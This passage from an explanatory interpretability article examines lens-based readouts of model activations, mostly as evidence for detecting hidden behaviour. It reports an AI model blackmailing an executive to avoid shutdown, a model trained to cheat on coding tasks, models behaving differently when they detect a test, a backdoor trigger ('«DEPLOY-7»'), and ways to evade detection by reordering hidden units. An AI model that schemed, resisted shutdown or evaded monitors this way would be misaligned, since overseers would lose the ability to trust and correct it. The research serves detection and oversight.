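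Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the lens vectors for number tokens were only weakly active before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the part of the activation that lens vectors can describe, or it may store them in directions that don't line up with the lens vectors for those tokens.

Their arithmetic experiment shows that the lens can capture some numbers. On the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", swapping 21, which the model had calculated itself, for 63 strongly raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17, which are in the prompt, had almost no effect. The number words in the larger test were also in the prompt, so they may behave more like 4 and 17 than like 21. Being in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the countries were in the prompt too.

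To decide between the two explanations, one could average the activations for each number word over many sentences and swap these averages instead of the lens vectors. If the answers changed, the model would be using a representation of the number that the lens vector misses. Unchanged answers would be weaker evidence for the other explanation, because the averages might miss that representation too.

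### Predicting behavior on new prompts

A readout can be useful even without an intervention if it predicts what a model will do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is an important case because models may behave better when they notice a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § labels each response, and the researchers checked whether activations from before § appears can predict it.

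For the Jacobian lens, they tested 22 readouts, each adding up the probabilities of words about evaluation or deployment in a different way. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a response with the sign gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the best of the 22 readouts, taken just before the model begins its reasoning.

| Prompts | AUC of the best Jacobian lens readout |
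|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 0.821 |
| BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.717 |

The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661 at the same position. The best result for activation oracles, copies of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, was 0.632. The lens did best, but choosing the best of 22 readouts on the same prompts makes it look better than it would on new prompts.

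On BBH, the first word of the prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign better than the lens does, with an AUC of 0.973. The lens may have detected the format of the question, or something correlated with it, instead of a thought about being tested. For the same reason, the 0.821 on WildChat would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt.

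The label is also imperfect. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not being evaluated, the sign fell to less than 1% of responses in every set of prompts where they tried this, so it does depend on the idea of a test. Without such a statement, the sign mostly appears when prompts look like exam questions. The model added it to 99.7% of answers on one multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 5% on a set of harmful requests. A readout that accurately detected suspicion about why someone had made a request could therefore score poorly against this label.

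Gurnee and colleagues report a higher AUC of 0.853 for a simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" in Claude Opus 4.6. But their labels came from another interpretability method, which describes activations in sentences, so the AUC measures agreement between two readouts. The other method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If a threshold on the lens score caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, it would find 158 of the 198 positions along with almost 19,000 others, so fewer than 1% of the positions it flagged would be correct.

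The same kind of content can still affect behavior. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. The change in written reasoning may explain part of the effect, since ablating the vectors also makes the model less likely to write those words. So a readout can be an unreliable detector across many kinds of prompts even though ablating its directions changes behavior on some of them.

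### Finding hidden behaviors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests whether lenses can reveal a backdoor when the investigator doesn't know the trigger. In one of the five types it tests, Qwen3.5-4B answers normally unless the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»", in which case it mentions whales in its answer. The study compares the model's weights before and after the backdoor training, finds the directions that changed most, and decodes them into words. With the J++-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens fitted to show known intermediate concepts, a word for the hidden behavior was among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

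A comparison that uses no lens does as well on the unmodified backdoors. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens whose logits the suspect model raises most often. This works because the training leaves traces even on texts without the trigger.

The lens has an advantage against some attempts to hide these traces. When the training penalized any departure from the original model on texts without the trigger, the target word fell far down the list in the output comparison, but the weight comparison with the J++-lens was mostly unaffected. An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering the model's hidden units, which changes the weights everywhere but leaves the model's behavior the same. The output comparison still works in that case.

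The study scores each list by the rank of a word chosen in advance, such as "whale", which a real investigator wouldn't know to look for, so its success rate is not a detection rate. The study also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one of them, the method ranked the trigger just as highly in the control, where the trigger had no effect on behavior. The method had found what the model had learned to recognize in the prompts, which isn't necessarily what switches on the hidden behavior.

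Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly. But many of these words already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words show that something unusual happened in training, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model will do on a given request.

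### Telling absent, unused and unnamed content apart

When a lens shows nothing, or a swap has no effect, the model may not represent the content, may represent it without using it for this behavior, or may use it in a form that the lens has no word for. The following steps distinguish these three cases.

1. Change the information in the text and check whether the behavior changes. For line breaks, this means comparing passages with lines of 40 and 60 characters. If the line breaks move, the model must be using the information in some form.

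2. Read the lens at all token positions and at all layers where its output makes sense, and compare the word's rank with those of related words that shouldn't be there. Then ask the model to name the content. If the word appears only after this question, as "adjective" did, its absence during the original task isn't due to a missing token or a generally faulty lens.

3. If the word is readable, swap it, including at the tokens of the source text. Apply the same swap to a question that asks for the content directly. If the answer to the question changes and the behavior doesn't, the behavior doesn't depend on this vector at the layers tested. If neither changes, the swap may simply have been too weak.

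4. Look for the content without the vocabulary. Take the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the property, remove the part that lens vectors can reproduce, and check that the rest still predicts the property in new texts. For a name of several tokens, also try a lens that covers whole phrases.

5. Change the activation along this new direction while holding the lens coordinates fixed, and compare the result with equally large changes in other directions. If the behavior changes as expected, the model uses the content in a form that the lens can't name. If the direction predicts the property but changing it does nothing, the content is probably present and unused, at least along that direction.

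Absence is the hardest of the three to establish. It is reasonable to conclude that the content is absent if neither the lens nor the new direction finds it, and the same methods find other content that the model is known to represent. This conclusion applies only to the layers and positions tested.

The experiments on Claude complete different parts of this procedure. "Spanish" passes the third step for the question's tokens, because the same swap changed the model's answers about the language but not the continuation. Tense reaches the fourth step because a direction outside the lens vectors tracks it, but that measurement alone doesn't show that the model uses this direction. The number words fail the third step, so both explanations remain open.

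*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) applies similar checks to who did what to whom, which no single word can express. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts in different roles. Interventions in the space of lens vectors didn't change how the models assigned the roles. But in two of three models, changes along the same directions, at the same places, had a small effect on what the models said about the roles. The intervention was therefore strong enough to affect those models, which makes the lack of effect on role assignment more informative. The study also uses controls to check whether a poor estimate of the directions, the choice of lens or a peculiarity of one model could explain the result.

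This limits what a monitor based on word lists can detect. "The assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" call for very different responses, but a list containing "assistant", "user" and "deceive" fits both.
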